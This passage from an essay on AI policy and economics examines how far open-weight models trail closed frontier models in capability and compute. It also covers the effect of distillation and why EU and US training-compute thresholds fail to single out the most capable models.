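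The budget in the final row is absurd, since it equals a year's output of the world economy, but the row clearly shows that the gap between the two developers shrinks toward zero on one measure and grows without limit on the other. Fogelson and colleagues, who extend the model, note that benchmark accuracy must converge in any case because no model can score above 100 percent. They apply the same reasoning to inference budgets, and add that returns to inference compute have so far diminished sharply even on METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit.

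Gundlach and colleagues' argument is about models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or synthetic data, where a model can learn skills that the text doesn't contain. They also note that a tiny difference in average loss can go with a large difference in ability, because only a few tokens in any text depend on, say, arithmetic. In a contest between two AI systems, they add, being slightly better may be enough to win nearly every time.

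Their data are mixed too. The best models in a fixed price range ($0.50 to $1 per million tokens) have been catching up quickly with the best models overall. They had only parameter counts as a rough substitute for training budgets, and by that measure the gap looked constant or growing.

The forecast also assumes that everyone has access to the same algorithms. Hooker notes that the belief in scale has led companies to stop publishing their research. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, a developer with $1,000 will not get the full 2.8-fold improvement each year. Some methods also help only in large training runs.

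### How far behind they are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is only a rough proxy for compute, but most of the leading open models come from Chinese developers whose known training runs are small. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at about three months.

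A lag of four months and a gap of 8 points don't quite match, since the frontier normally takes more than six months to gain 8 points. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, and the best closed models may have improved since then. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 points when it came out in April 2026. A closed model had first passed that score five months earlier, but by April the best closed models were near 159. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example from June, in which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the newest closed model was well ahead of both.

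The lag is longer on some tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about 7 months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In October, it estimated 6 to 7 months for computer security, where AISI's estimate is 4 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to. Some of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

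Epoch AI's table from May lists training compute for several of these models. Its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
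| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 scored within 2 points of Grok 4 in the same month, with about a hundredth of the compute. DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year while its training compute rose only 27 percent. About half of that gain came in the first month, when it added reasoning training to produce R1. The table has no compute figures for Kimi K2.6 and the other open models of spring 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether keeping up now takes more compute.

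### Learning from the leaders

These developers could learn from published research and from the output of stronger models, and their FLOP counts don't include the compute the leaders used.

Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier worked example, and both developers have equally good algorithms, Kimi K2.5 should be roughly a year behind. But it came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower. Its developer, Moonshot, may have had better algorithms, Epoch AI may have overestimated GPT-5's compute, or Moonshot may have distilled stronger models. There seems to be no public measurement of how much distillation shortens the lag.

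Distillation also affects the evidence from Mertens and colleagues. They found that the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers. The trend ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues count such teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce". That is reasonable for comparing companies, but training the teacher also took compute.

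Followers learn from the leaders' models, so a lag of four months doesn't mean that a developer with a tenth of the compute could have reached the same level alone four months later. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, the followers might close the remaining gap and then slow down. A fair test would need a developer with little compute and no access to the output of stronger models, but text from such models is now all over the web.

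### Laws that single out models by compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Gundlach and colleagues give 10²⁶ FLOP as the corresponding figure in US policy.

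By Epoch AI's estimates, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers the first Mistral Large, which was released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 121 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The threshold doesn't cover Kimi K2.5, which scores 27 points higher, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the frontier. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

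Lowering the threshold would not fix this. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover Kimi K2.5, but it would also cover Llama 3 70B, which has an ECI of 123. It would still miss DeepSeek-V3.2. Efficiency varies so much between models that no single compute threshold separates the capable ones from the rest.

A compute threshold is more useful for finding the first models at a new level of capability, since these have mostly come from large training runs. Regulators then have some months before models below the threshold catch up. Gundlach and colleagues call this a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can study powerful models and design safeguards. The measured lags suggest a window of about four months for general capability and perhaps half a year for computer security. As an example of the risks once the window closes, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model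 GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to look at data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well as compute. If followers rely heavily on distillation, regulators could also delay them by limiting how much text outsiders can collect from the leading models. That would do little to slow a developer whose efficiency comes from its own research.
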